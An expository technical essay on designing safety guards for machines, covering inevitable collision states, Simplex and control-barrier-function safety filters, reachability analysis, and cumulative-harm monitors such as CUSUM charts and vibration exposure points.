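In *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a robotics textbook, LaValle illustrates inevitable collision with a vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, 2 metres from a large wall. At very low speeds, the set of inevitable collision states is almost the same as the obstacle. As speed rises, the set extends further in front of the obstacle, and in the simplest case its depth grows with the square of the speed.

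This is why a trigger based only on present distance fails at higher speeds. Suppose a guard applies the brakes whenever something is within 1 metre, with the same brakes and reaction time as before. At half a metre per second, the vehicle stops after about 16 centimetres. The guard works up to about 1.6 metres per second. Above that, once the trigger fires, the vehicle will hit a fixed obstacle unless it can steer around it. At 4 metres per second, it travels 80 centimetres before the brakes act and hits the obstacle at 3.9 metres per second, even though the sensor, program and brakes all worked correctly.

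Slow trials can easily hide this failure. A team that tests the guard at 1 metre per second will see it stop the vehicle every time, and those results will not show that the same guard is useless at 4 metres per second.

Ideally, a guard would act just before the machine enters an inevitable collision state. For a vehicle that can only brake on a straight track, this means acting when the distance falls to v t + v²/(2a), so the guard needs only one extra input, the speed. The general case is much harder. LaValle writes that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state is an inevitable collision state. He gives the example of a small aeroplane that flies into a network of caves and may be unable to avoid a crash from the moment it enters, or perhaps from some point before the entrance. Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014), in *Determining states of inevitable collision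 using reachability analysis*, later calculated sets of these states by working out which states a robot can reach, but their example algorithm handles only static surroundings. For aircraft that can't stop in the air, *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) tests whether a collision-free path exists instead of whether there is room to brake.

A simple guard can avoid most of this difficulty by considering only braking. It will then treat some states as lost when steering could still save the machine, so it will sometimes err on the safe side by stopping earlier than necessary.

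Fraichard's paper sets out three requirements for safe motion. A machine has to take account of its own dynamics, of how other objects will move, and of the whole future, since avoiding a collision for the next two seconds may only postpone it. Among static obstacles, the machine only has to look ahead for as long as it needs to stop. In 2007, Fraichard compared robots in real use with these requirements. Automated forklifts and container carriers braked for unexpected objects but ignored the objects' own motion, and collisions occurred. Several museum guide robots also failed at least one requirement, yet had run in crowds without noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectured that the visitors had avoided the robots. Brooks's laboratory evidence has the same weakness, because a good record among alert adults is little evidence of how a guard would perform around someone who doesn't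 see the machine.

### What the guard has to trust

Each refinement lets the machine work faster or closer to people, but it also adds a new source of error to the guard. The important errors are those that make the calculated distance too short.

| What the guard uses | Benefit | Dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| Constants that someone set at installation | No calculation while the machine runs | The brake wears, or people approach faster than K |
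| The machine's own speed | A smaller gap when the machine is slow | The speed reading is too low |
| Braking data for each load and position | A smaller gap with a light load | The operator enters the wrong load |
| The person's position and speed | A smaller gap when the person stands still or walks away | The sensor misses the person, or the person suddenly speeds up |

The machine's own speed is probably the most worthwhile extra input to measure. In the earlier example, the robot needed a safety distance of 1.55 metres at 1.5 metres per second. At 0.3 metres per second, the distance falls to 0.63 metres, even if the guard is still set for a person walking at full speed. The measurement comes from the machine itself, and engineers can check it by comparing two independent speed sensors.

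Braking data must match the load the robot is carrying, so the safety argument depends on the load setting that someone enters. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard requires checksums and protection against unauthorised changes for such settings. A checksum can detect that a number was corrupted, but not that someone entered 5 kilograms for a 20-kilogram part.

Tracking people is the most doubtful addition. If tracking indicates that a person is standing still, the guard can drop the 0.8 metres for human movement and let the robot approach to within 0.75 metres. But the person could start moving a moment later, and the robot would still need half a second to stop. Parma and colleagues therefore measure acceleration as well as speed, and treat the acceleration as constant while the robot brakes. They acknowledge that real human movement is jerkier than that and rely on the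 fixed allowance C, a margin that somebody had to choose, to absorb the difference.

Tracking can also add delay. Podgorelec and colleagues' laser system took 0.2 seconds between scans and another 0.2 seconds to process the data, a total of 0.4 seconds compared with the reaction time of 0.1 seconds in the example. When the robot and the person approach each other at a combined 3.1 metres per second, the extra 0.3 seconds adds 0.93 metres to the required distance, more than the 0.8 metres that tracking could remove by detecting that the person was standing still.

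Podgorelec and colleagues first choose a robot speed from current readings, then use a forecast of the person's and robot's movements only to lower that speed. A bad forecast may slow the robot unnecessarily, but it can't make the robot go faster than the current readings allow. Designers can therefore add a complicated predictor without proving that it is right, as long as the simpler calculation from current readings is sound and the predictor doesn't delay it.

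### The case for worst-case constants

A designer can avoid these complications by assuming the highest machine speed, the heaviest load and a person always walking straight towards the hazard, then calculating a single fixed distance. Podgorelec and colleagues took this approach to stopping time. They used 0.512 seconds, the figure for their robot at top speed with a 25-kilogram load, although the test load weighed half a kilogram. The robot sometimes stopped unnecessarily, but the assumption caused no missed stops.

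A single fixed trigger distance works well where the machine is slow or has plenty of space, but it is restrictive for fast machines. The vehicle in the earlier example needs 4.8 metres to stop from 4 metres per second. With a fixed trigger at that distance, it might hardly move in a warehouse, because it would stop 4.8 metres from a pallet even when travelling at half a metre per second, although 16 centimetres would be enough.

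In simulations by Parma and colleagues, a robot that followed the classical speed limit, with people assumed to approach at 1.6 metres per second, averaged 15 percent of its programmed speed and completed 41 laps of its task in 15,000 seconds. With a safety filter, a guard that uses a model of the motion to adjust commands, it completed 994. The comparison favours the filter, which could steer the arm off its path while the classical controller could only slow it down, and the filter's detours were large enough to risk hitting fixed equipment. But a factory that gets 41 laps instead of several hundred has a strong reason to replace the constants with a model, or to turn the guard off.

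Worst-case constants also don't always cover the worst case. The 1.6 metres per second in these formulas is a brisk walk, and covering a runner at 4 metres per second would mean increasing the robot's separation distance from 1.55 to 2.75 metres. Even a simple guard depends on a judgement about people, but someone makes that judgement once, before the machine starts, and an inspector can find it and challenge it.

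## Control-theory guarantees and what breaks them

A power press can stop and stay stopped, but an aircraft in flight can't, nor can a two-wheeled balancing robot, which falls over when its motors lose power. Such machines need continuous control to stay safe, so the guard needs a second controller that can take over from the first. Engineers can use control theory and a mathematical model of how the machine moves to prove that the takeover works.

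### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, the best-known design of this kind, for factories that were afraid to update their software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose researchers had found a way to improve yield and quality. The line manager opposed installing it because the last attempt to change the control program had shut the process down. Running the program on several computers and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this problem. The new version has no effect unless most of the computers run it, and if most of them do, the others can't outvote its bugs.

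Simplex adds a backup controller and a decision module to the main controller. The backup performs less well but is simple enough to verify. The decision module monitors the machine and switches to the backup when letting the main controller continue would be dangerous.

In a demonstration, Sha and colleagues used a personal computer to balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that pivots at its lower end and falls over without constant correction. They invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked. They report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. They don't give the number of attempts, so this is more an illustration than a test.

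Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle using the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small, verified checker confirms that its output has the same items as the input, in the right order. The slow program takes over if the check fails or the fast one runs out of time.

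Machines are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a single steering command is correct. Sha's decision module therefore checks only where a command would lead. It rejects commands that might make the machine unstable and allows all others. The Boeing 777, for example, has a complex normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilize it.

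### When the backup can still recover

A cart moving toward a wall at 4 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it at 4 metres per second squared, needs v²/(2a) = 2 metres to stop. A decision module that checked only the next instant would switch too late, as would a guard with a short fixed trigger distance.

*A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, defines a recoverable state as one in which the backup controller can take over and keep the machine safe from then on. The definition has no time limit because it is generally not known how long the backup will need to overcome the machine's momentum. The decision module must switch to the backup whenever the main controller could take the machine out of the recoverable states before the next check.

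If the cart's backup controller brakes as hard as possible, the cart is recoverable at 4 metres per second as long as the wall is at least 2 metres away. Suppose the main controller can accelerate the cart at 2 metres per second squared. In 0.1 seconds, it could bring the cart 0.41 metres closer and raise its speed to 4.2 metres per second, from which the cart needs another 2.21 metres to stop. The module therefore has to switch when the wall is 2.62 metres away. If it can read the main controller's command and the command is to coast, it can wait until the wall is 2.4 metres away.

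Someone has to work out the recoverable set before the module can use it. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, point out that many papers on Simplex assume the backup controller is verified and the switching rule is correct. Without that verification, Simplex provides none of its intended safety guarantees.

Even a careful proof usually covers fewer states than the backup could handle, because the analysis rounds its errors in the cautious direction. The module then switches to the backup when it doesn't need to. *Real time reachability for verified simplex design* describes a method that reduces this problem by moving part of the calculation to run time. On an inverted pendulum with limited motor strength, the method gave a usable region 227 percent larger than an earlier method had. Maderbacher and colleagues also enlarge the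 region at run time, by analysing the states that the main controller tries to enter.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes another option, which does without a verified backup. An unverified planner proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the main controller's next command and should end in something the machine can do safely forever, such as standing still. The decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if every step is safe. Otherwise, the machine continues with the last sequence that passed. In one simulation, neural networks steering a group of F-16 aircraft caused a collision without the check. With the check, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

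This removes one hard proof, but the decision module becomes much bigger because it now contains a simulator, and it depends on an accurate model of the aircraft. A module that rejects every new plan would also meet Mehmood and colleagues' definition of correctness. They therefore prove in a second theorem that the main controller keeps full control if it issues only recoverable commands and the planner and module are as good as possible.

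### Control barrier functions

Simplex either leaves the main controller alone or replaces it. A safety filter can make a smaller correction, such as braking a little earlier, and most current designs use a control barrier function to calculate how much correction is needed. Parma and colleagues' filter was of this type.

The designer starts with a function h of the machine's state x that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The state might include position and speed. The model gives the rate at which the state changes:

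ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here u is the command, f describes how the machine moves by itself and g describes the effect of the command. From this, the designer can calculate ḣ, the rate at which h changes. The filter accepts a command only if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. (The general theory allows any suitable increasing function of h in place of α h.) If α is 1 per second and h is 2 metres, h may fall by at most 2 metres per second. As h gets smaller, it has to fall more slowly, and at h = 0 it can't fall at all. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore stays there. The function h counts as a control barrier function only if every state in the safe set has at least one available command that meets the condition.

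There may be many such commands, so the filter picks the one nearest to what the main controller asked for. In the form that van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) use in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, it solves this problem many times a second:

minimise ‖u − u_main‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

If the main controller's command already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition. Finding that change means solving a quadratic program, a standard type of problem with fast solution methods.

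### A cart approaching a wall

The guarantee depends on the choice of h. For the cart, the obvious choice, the gap d, leaves the braking command b out of the condition. The cart is safe as long as d is above zero, but d shrinks at the cart's speed v, so ḣ = −v, which doesn't contain b.

Suppose α is 1 per second and the cart is 4.1 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 4 metres per second. The condition is −4 ≥ −4.1, which is true whatever the brakes are doing, so the filter would let the cart accelerate. A tenth of a second later the gap is about 3.7 metres and the condition is false. No command can make it true at that instant, because braking takes time to change the speed. The optimisation therefore has no solution, although the cart could still stop easily. If α were 10, the condition would not fail until the gap was 0.4 metres, when it would be too late to stop.

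*When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard term "relative degree" for the number of times a designer must differentiate h before the command appears. For the gap it is two. One solution is to add a second layer that keeps v ≤ γd, where γ is another constant, by braking before the cart exceeds that limit. To follow the limit to a standstill, the cart must decelerate at γv. With γ = 2 per second, the limit allows the cart to travel at 4 metres per second when it is 2 metres from the wall, but it would need brakes twice as strong as it has. With γ = 1 per second, its own brakes are enough, but at that speed it has to stay at least 4 metres away, twice its stopping distance.

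A better choice puts the brakes into h from the start:

h = d − v²/(2a)

This is the gap minus the distance the cart needs to stop, where a is its maximum braking. Differentiating gives ḣ = −v + vb/a, which does contain b. Putting this into the condition and solving for b gives

b ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

The table shows the least braking that the filter accepts at 4 metres per second, with a = 4 and α = 1.

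| Gap to the wall | h | Least braking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8 m | None; the cart may accelerate by up to 4 m/s² |
| 6 m | 4 m | None, but the cart may not accelerate |
| 4 m | 2 m | 2 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0 m | 4 m/s², the maximum |

The filter never requires more than the maximum braking as long as h is at least zero, so it always has a command to choose. Increasing α makes it wait longer and then brake harder, which brings it closer to a Simplex switch. This guard is still small, with two inputs, distance and speed, and a few multiplications and divisions.

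### When the model is wrong

The term v²/(2a) gives the correct stopping distance only if a matches the deceleration the brakes can actually produce. Suppose the designer measured a as 4 metres per second squared, but a wet floor has reduced it to 2.8. The filter still treats 4 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres as safe. The cart needs 2.86 metres to stop, so even with full braking it hits the wall at about 2.2 metres per second. The filter reports no fault, because its formula placed the cart in the safe set when braking started.

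Early braking can hide the error. With α = 1 and a clear run-up from 6 metres, the filter brakes early enough for the cart to stop in time even on the wet floor. A team that tested only long approaches would wrongly conclude that the filter could cope with weak brakes. The cart hits the wall if it comes round a corner and the wall is only 2 metres away.

Delay also lengthens the stopping distance. If a braking command takes 0.1 seconds to have any effect, a cart moving at 4 metres per second travels another 0.4 metres and needs 2.4 metres to stop even on a dry floor. With both the delay and the wet floor, it needs 3.26 metres. Sensor errors can make the filter underestimate the stopping distance. If the speed sensor reads 3.6 metres per second instead of 4, the filter calculates 1.62 metres when the true figure for a dry floor, without the delay, is 2 metres.

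Simplex depends on a model in the same way. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, point out that physical damage can change how a machine moves while the decision module keeps using a recoverable set calculated for the undamaged machine. One of their examples is an inverted pendulum on a cart whose damaged wheel increases friction. They add a monitor that estimates how far the machine's motion departs from the model and switches to a more robust backup controller when the estimate gets too large.

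### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

One line of algebra gives the recoverable set for the cart. Most machines have no such formula, and a designer who guesses a barrier function may exclude many safe states. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the whole set, even when a disturbance such as wind or a slippery floor acts in the worst possible way within stated limits.

The method treats the problem as a game. Let ℓ(x) be a margin, such as the gap to the wall. The controller chooses commands u to keep the margin up, and an imaginary opponent chooses disturbances w to push it down. The value of a state is the lowest margin that ever occurs when both sides play as well as they can:

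V(x) = max_u min_w min_t ℓ(x(t))

A state is recoverable exactly when V(x) is at least zero (or above zero, if touching the wall counts as a collision). To calculate V, a computer divides the range of possible states into a grid and sets V equal to ℓ at every point. It then works backwards in time. At each point, it finds the best command against the worst disturbance, looks up V at the state one small step later, and sets V to the lower of that value and ℓ. It repeats this until the values stop changing.

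For the cart, the result is the same d − v²/(2a) as before, except that a is now the weakest braking the disturbance can cause. If braking can range from 2.8 to 4 metres per second squared, a is 2.8, and a cart moving at 4 metres per second needs at least 2.86 metres to stay in the set. The answer is complete only for the range of disturbances the designer specified.

The drawback is the size of the grid. With 100 points per dimension, the cart's distance and speed give 10,000 cells. A balancing robot has four dimensions (position, tilt and the speed of each), which give 10⁸ cells, or 400 megabytes at four bytes per value. A drone's position and velocity in space take six dimensions and 10¹² cells, or 4 terabytes, even if the designer ignores how the drone tilts. An arm with six joints has twelve dimensions and would need 10²⁴ cells. Yang and colleagues note that for reachability methods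 in general, the number of regions to explore tends to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A designer can do the calculation in advance, so the guard only has to look up a value. But nobody can inspect a table of 10⁸ numbers the way an inspector checks a light curtain with a tape measure. Users have to trust the program that produced the table, and rerun it if the load, the brakes or the layout changes.

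### Repairs and their price

The simplest repair is to design for the worst case. If the cart's brakes might deliver only 2.8 metres per second squared and the delay might be 0.1 seconds, the designer can use

h = d − 0.1v − v²/5.6

At 4 metres per second, the cart must then be at least 3.26 metres from the wall instead of 2. At a distance of 2 metres, it may travel at only about 3.1 metres per second. These limits apply on dry floors too, which is why much recent work tries to reduce the margin when conditions are good.

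*Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026) applies a safety filter to an ideal model of the machine, while an adaptive controller learns to make the real machine follow the model. The filter adds a margin that depends on the gap between the two, so it becomes less restrictive as the real machine follows the model more closely. The margin doesn't disappear, because part of it covers the worst error that might remain in the controller's estimates.

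Limited motors cause a different problem, since the safest command may be one that the motor can't deliver. Fikri (2026), in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, studies a two-wheeled balancing robot in which a single motor torque has to satisfy several constraints at once. The filter estimates the disturbance as the robot moves and calculates how wrong the estimate could be. This error bound settles at or below

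ω/λ + κw

where ω is the fastest rate at which the disturbance can change, λ is the speed of the estimator, w is the largest model error, and κ is how strongly model error affects the estimate. A faster estimator reduces the first term but not the second.

Fikri's filter then computes the range of torques that satisfy every constraint for every disturbance within the bound. If the range is empty, the filter can report that no permitted torque is provably safe. In simulations of 16 extreme combinations of model error, the range was never empty and the robot stayed within its limits. But the torque reached 1.173 of the available 1.18 newton metres, leaving a reserve of only about 0.007 for anything worse than the assumed bounds.

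Backup controllers are another way to deal with limited motors. Van Wijk and colleagues explain that a small set of states in which a machine can stay safely is often much easier to find than a large one. The guard simulates what would happen if the backup controller took over immediately. If the machine would reach the small set within a fixed time without breaking a constraint on the way, the guard treats its current state as safe. For the cart, the small set is standing still in front of the wall, and the backup controller is full braking. The guard has to run this simulation in every cycle, and in practice it checks the constraint only at selected moments along the predicted path.

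Van Wijk and colleagues mainly contribute a way to allow for imperfect sensors. They draw an envelope around the predicted path, wide enough to contain the true path despite sensor error, and require the whole envelope to be safe. In a simplified version for the cart, suppose the speed reading could be wrong by 0.2 metres per second and the gap reading by 0.1 metres. At a reading of 4 metres per second, the cart then needs a measured gap of 0.1 + 4.2²/8, or about 2.3 metres, instead of 2.

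*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) proposes several backup controllers that run at different rates, so that the machine can save processor time by using a less demanding one when that is enough. This adds another switching rule that must be correct.

Each of these proofs still needs something to stay within known bounds.

| Work | What it allows for | What it still assumes |
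|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Damage that changes how the machine moves | Known bounds on the change, a minimum time between failures, and no sensor or actuator failures |
| Autenrieb and colleagues | Partly unknown dynamics and motor strength | Known bounds on motor strength and on the errors in the controller's estimates |
| Fikri | Changing disturbances, some model error and limited torque | An exactly known state, known bounds on model error and on how fast the disturbance changes, and an exactly known response to commands |
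| van Wijk and colleagues | Noisy sensors and limited motors | Bounded noise, a known bound on the estimation error, and an exact model |

The wet floor is a good test of these assumptions because it weakens the cart's response to a braking command, so neither Fikri's guarantee nor that of van Wijk and colleagues covers it. It may also count as an actuator failure for Wang and colleagues. Autenrieb and colleagues allow for weaker actuators, but somebody has to supply the bounds, and their proof sets no limit on how hard the motors can push. Van Wijk and colleagues mention that their earlier papers handle model error, but those papers assume perfect knowledge of the state, so they don't cover a cart that has both weak brakes and a bad speed sensor.

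### A filter that keeps its constraint while the machine diverges

Even with a perfect model, a filter can cause trouble in a part of the machine that its constraint doesn't mention. Choi and colleagues show this with a system of three variables:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u, ẋ₃ = 3x₁ + x₂ + a x₃

In this system, a is a constant and does not denote braking. The filter has to keep x₁ from going below zero. When a is −1, x₃ tends to decay on its own, and the filtered system settles as intended. When a is 1, x₃ tends to grow, and the main controller has to counteract that growth. Once x₃ is positive, the controller can reduce it only by making x₁ fall faster than the filter permits. In the simulation, x₁ stayed above zero as guaranteed, but x₃ grew without limit.

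In this run, the main controller would have kept x₁ above zero without the filter. The filter intervened because x₁ was approaching zero too quickly, and this made a stable system unstable. Choi and colleagues conclude that a designer must not use the filter in such a case.

The second example is a pole on a moving cart. The pole may lean by at most 60 degrees, but the main controller, which tries to hold it at 55, would overshoot the limit. The filter keeps the pole within 60 degrees by pushing the cart sideways, but the cart gains momentum and drifts away. The constraint doesn't include the cart's position, so the filter would behave the same way if a person were standing beside the cart.

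Adding a second condition that keeps the cart's motion bounded solved the problem in simulation. However, two conditions can conflict, and then a designer often has to relax one. Choi and colleagues prove that the conflict can't arise if certain requirements are met, but their proof assumes motors of unlimited strength. They acknowledge that the limits of real motors could make the rest of the machine harder to stabilise.

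The theorem about control barrier functions still holds, because it concerns only the constraint that the designer wrote down. It guarantees that h never falls below zero if the machine starts in the safe set and moves as the model predicts, every disturbance and measurement error stays within its assumed bound, and the filter can always find a command. The cart therefore won't hit the wall as long as its brakes deliver at least the deceleration in the formula, without delay, and its sensors are accurate. The proof assumes that deceleration, so someone has to measure it, preferably in poor conditions such as on a wet floor.

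## Slow and spread-out harms that stay below every threshold

The cart's guard has one collision to prevent. Other harms consist of many small steps, each of them acceptable by itself.

Suppose a guard on a payment program rejects any transfer above $100. If the program makes 500 transfers of $99, $49,500 leaves the account without any rejections. A lower cap helps only if the program can't make up for it with more transfers. A cap on each transfer limits the total only to the cap multiplied by the number of transfers the system has time to make. At one transfer a minute, a $100 cap permits $144,000 a day, and keeping the day's total under $1,000 would require a cap of 69 cents.

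A cumulative limit solves this. The guard keeps a running total and rejects any transfer that would take the total past the limit. With a daily limit of $1,000, the guard allows ten transfers of $99 and rejects the eleventh. The trading firm Knight Capital needed such a limit in 2012, when its software sent a huge number of ordinary-looking orders.

Adding more guards doesn't help either. If N machines each have a guard with a cap of c, together the guards limit the total only to N × c. A thousand accounts, each with a $1,000 daily limit, can lose $1 million in a day while every guard works correctly. The remedy depends on whether the harm adds up within one machine or across many, and on whether anyone has defined the quantity to add.

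### Shewhart charts and cumulative sums

Dollar amounts are exact, but physical readings fluctuate, so a small harmful rise can be hard to tell from noise. Factory statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1920s. One of their standard charts works much like a guard without memory, and another works much like a guard with memory.

A Shewhart chart judges each reading alone. It signals when a reading is more than three standard deviations from the normal mean. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the deviations instead. To detect a rise, it uses the rule

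Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + yₙ − k)

where yₙ is how far reading n is above the normal mean, in standard deviations. C starts at zero, and the chart signals when C exceeds a limit h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains why the rule subtracts k and never lets C go below zero. A plain sum of random deviations wanders further from zero over time even when nothing is wrong. Subtracting k pulls the sum back down, so only a sustained rise of more than k pushes it up. The best k is half the rise that the designer wants to detect.

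A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, applies this to 15 simulated readings with a normal mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh reading, the mean rises to about 56.5. The table shows the sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Reading | Value | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
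| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 (signal) |

The CUSUM signals on the fifth reading after the change. The Shewhart chart would need a reading above 65 to signal, and none of the 15 reaches 61. The highest value in the series, 60.7, came before the change, so any single threshold low enough to catch the later readings would have given a false alarm first.

The result from one series could be luck, so statisticians compare charts by average run length, the average number of readings before a signal. The chapter calculates it for both charts. A tutorial from the statistics software maker JMP gives matching figures and adds the row for a quarter of a standard deviation.

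| Rise in the mean, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects rises of half and one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, and gives fewer false alarms, with an average of one per 465 readings compared with one per 370. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for large jumps, so factories often run both.

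These figures assume that each reading is independent of the last. Bourazas shows that if half of each deviation carries over to the next reading, a CUSUM designed for one false alarm in 200 readings gives one in 38. A guard that samples a motor's temperature a hundred times a second will get strongly correlated readings, so its designer can't take a limit straight from the table.

Averages are also of limited use against a faulty controller, whose errors needn't be random. The CUSUM rule still guarantees that, if the chart hasn't signalled, the deviations in any run of n readings add up to at most kn + h. With the settings above, 100 readings can add up to at most 55 standard deviations, while a Shewhart limit of three permits nearly 300. But the bound keeps growing with n. A steady excess of 0.4 standard deviations, without noise, never lifts C above zero, and after 1,000 readings it adds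 up to 400. A CUSUM therefore limits how fast harm can build up, but not the lifetime total. If that total is what injures people, the guard has to keep a running sum with nothing subtracted.

### Vibration over a working day

Vibration from power tools such as grinders and breakers can damage the blood vessels, nerves and joints in users' hands. *Directive 2002/44/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) sets two daily values for this hand-arm vibration, both averaged over eight hours. When a worker's exposure exceeds the action value of 2.5 metres per second squared, the employer must take measures to reduce it. No worker's exposure may exceed the limit value of 5 metres per second squared.

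The average gives more weight to strong vibration. If a worker uses several tools, each with vibration a for T hours, the daily exposure is

A(8) = √(Σ a²T / 8)

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), converts vibration exposure into points that employers can add up. In HSE's *Exposure points system and ready-reckoner*, the action value equals 100 points and the limit value equals 400. A tool contributes 2a²T points, where a is its vibration in metres per second squared and T is the hours of use, so three hours at 5 metres per second squared gives 150 points. The points rise in proportion to time and to the square of the vibration, so doubling the vibration quadruples them.

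Suppose one worker uses a breaker at 20 metres per second squared for six minutes, and another uses a sander at 6 metres per second squared for eight hours. The first collects 80 points, which is below the action value, and the second collects 576, which is well above the limit. A trigger that responds only to the momentary reading cannot stop the sander without also stopping the breaker, because the breaker's reading is higher even though its use is safer.

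A trigger at 5 metres per second squared would keep an eight-hour day within the limit, but a ten-hour day could still exceed the limit by reaching 500 points. The trigger would also make many tools unusable. HSE's rule of thumb is that using a hammer-action tool for more than about 15 minutes a day is likely to exceed the action value. That corresponds to vibration of about 14 metres per second squared, nearly three times the trigger.

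A timer does much better. HSE's *The hand-arm vibration exposure calculator* (2025) works out how long a worker can use each tool before reaching the exposure action value and the exposure limit value. For a tool vibrating at 10 metres per second squared, those times are half an hour and two hours. A guard built into the tool could count the time its motor runs and cut the power at two hours.

The law on noise uses both kinds of trigger. The European Union (2003) set a limit of 87 decibels for average exposure over an eight-hour day and a limit of 200 pascals for peak sound pressure. The peak limit presumably exists because one very loud bang can injure an ear even if the rest of the day is quiet. Factories run a Shewhart chart alongside a CUSUM for the same reason.

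### What the guard's memory requires

The memory itself costs almost nothing. The difficulties come from deciding what the count should cover and protecting it.

The designer first has to choose a window, the period over which the guard adds things up. The European Union's vibration rules show how much this choice matters. Governments may let some workers exceed the daily limit if their average over 40 hours stays below it, which allows just under 2,000 points a week. A worker who gets 90 points on each of four days and 1,600 on the fifth stays within that total, even though 1,600 is four times the daily limit. The exception applies only to workers who are usually below the action value. It also requires evidence that the uneven pattern is less risky than steady exposure at the limit, and a guard can't get that evidence by adding up points.

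The reset rule can also leave a gap. If a payment guard resets its $1,000 daily total at midnight, the program can send $990 at 11:59 and another $990 two minutes later. A rolling 24-hour window closes this gap, but the guard then has to record when each transfer happened. Keeping one total per minute takes 1,440 numbers instead of one. An exponentially weighted average needs only one stored number. After each reading x, the guard replaces its average z with λx + (1 − λ)z, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, so old readings count for less and less. With λ = 0.2 and a suitable limit, the chapter's table gives average run lengths of 40 and 10 for rises of half and one standard deviation, nearly the same as for the CUSUM. The weighted average works for detecting a change, but not for harms that don't fade, such as money that has left the account.

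Any daily limit also depends on a clock. If the main controller can set the clock, it can start a new day at any time, and the guard is no longer independent. The guard also loses its independence if the controller can reset the total to zero by restarting the guard. A guard on a vibrating tool has to keep its count when someone changes the battery, so it needs storage that survives a power cut and a way to detect corrupted data. If the count is lost, the cautious choice is to assume the worker has reached the limit.

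Statisticians use a milder version of this rule. In 1982, Lucas and Crosier proposed restarting the CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero after a stoppage, in case the repair hasn't worked. With the settings above, this cuts the average time to detect a rise of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the average interval between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

A CUSUM also needs a baseline, the mean and spread of normal readings, estimated from data. In the chapter's simulation of a standard calibration study, the estimated spread was too small half the time, and in one case in ten it was less than 90 percent of the true value. Limits based on too small an estimate are too narrow and cause extra false alarms. Widening them to allow for the error slows detection slightly.

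If a guard regularly recalculates its baseline to allow for aging machines and changing seasons, the baseline can follow a slow harm. Suppose the guard compares each reading with the average of the previous 100, and the readings rise by 0.002 standard deviations each time. Each new reading is only about 0.1 standard deviations above the baseline, so a CUSUM with k = 0.5 stays at zero. After 10,000 readings, the level has risen by 20 standard deviations. Organizations can drift in much the same way when people come to accept each small departure from the rules as normal. A fixed baseline doesn't follow the harm, but someone then has to decide when a change in the machine is legitimate.

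### One limit for many machines

A counter in each tool doesn't protect a worker who uses two tools. If the grinder and the drill each stop at 400 points, the worker can collect 800. The harm builds up in the person's hands, so the counter has to track each person's total across tools. That could mean a badge that each tool reads before it starts, and the tools would then have to communicate.

Fixed equal shares, like those of the car chargers, need no communication but waste whatever a machine doesn't use. A shared counter avoids this waste but has to handle simultaneous requests. Suppose the common limit is $10,000, the total is $9,900, and two programs both check the total before either sends $99. Both checks pass, and the total ends at $10,098. To prevent this, the counter has to reserve the money when it approves a request, so every transfer has to wait for a reply over the network.

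Web advertising provides a worked example. The W3C, which sets standards for the web, is developing a system that lets advertisers count how many people bought something after seeing an ad, without identifying anyone. Each count includes random noise but still leaks a little information about the people counted. Differential privacy, the mathematical theory behind the system, measures this leak as privacy loss. Each browser keeps a separate budget of privacy loss for each advertiser. If 50 advertisers with a budget of 1 each pool their counts, their losses can add up to as much as 50.

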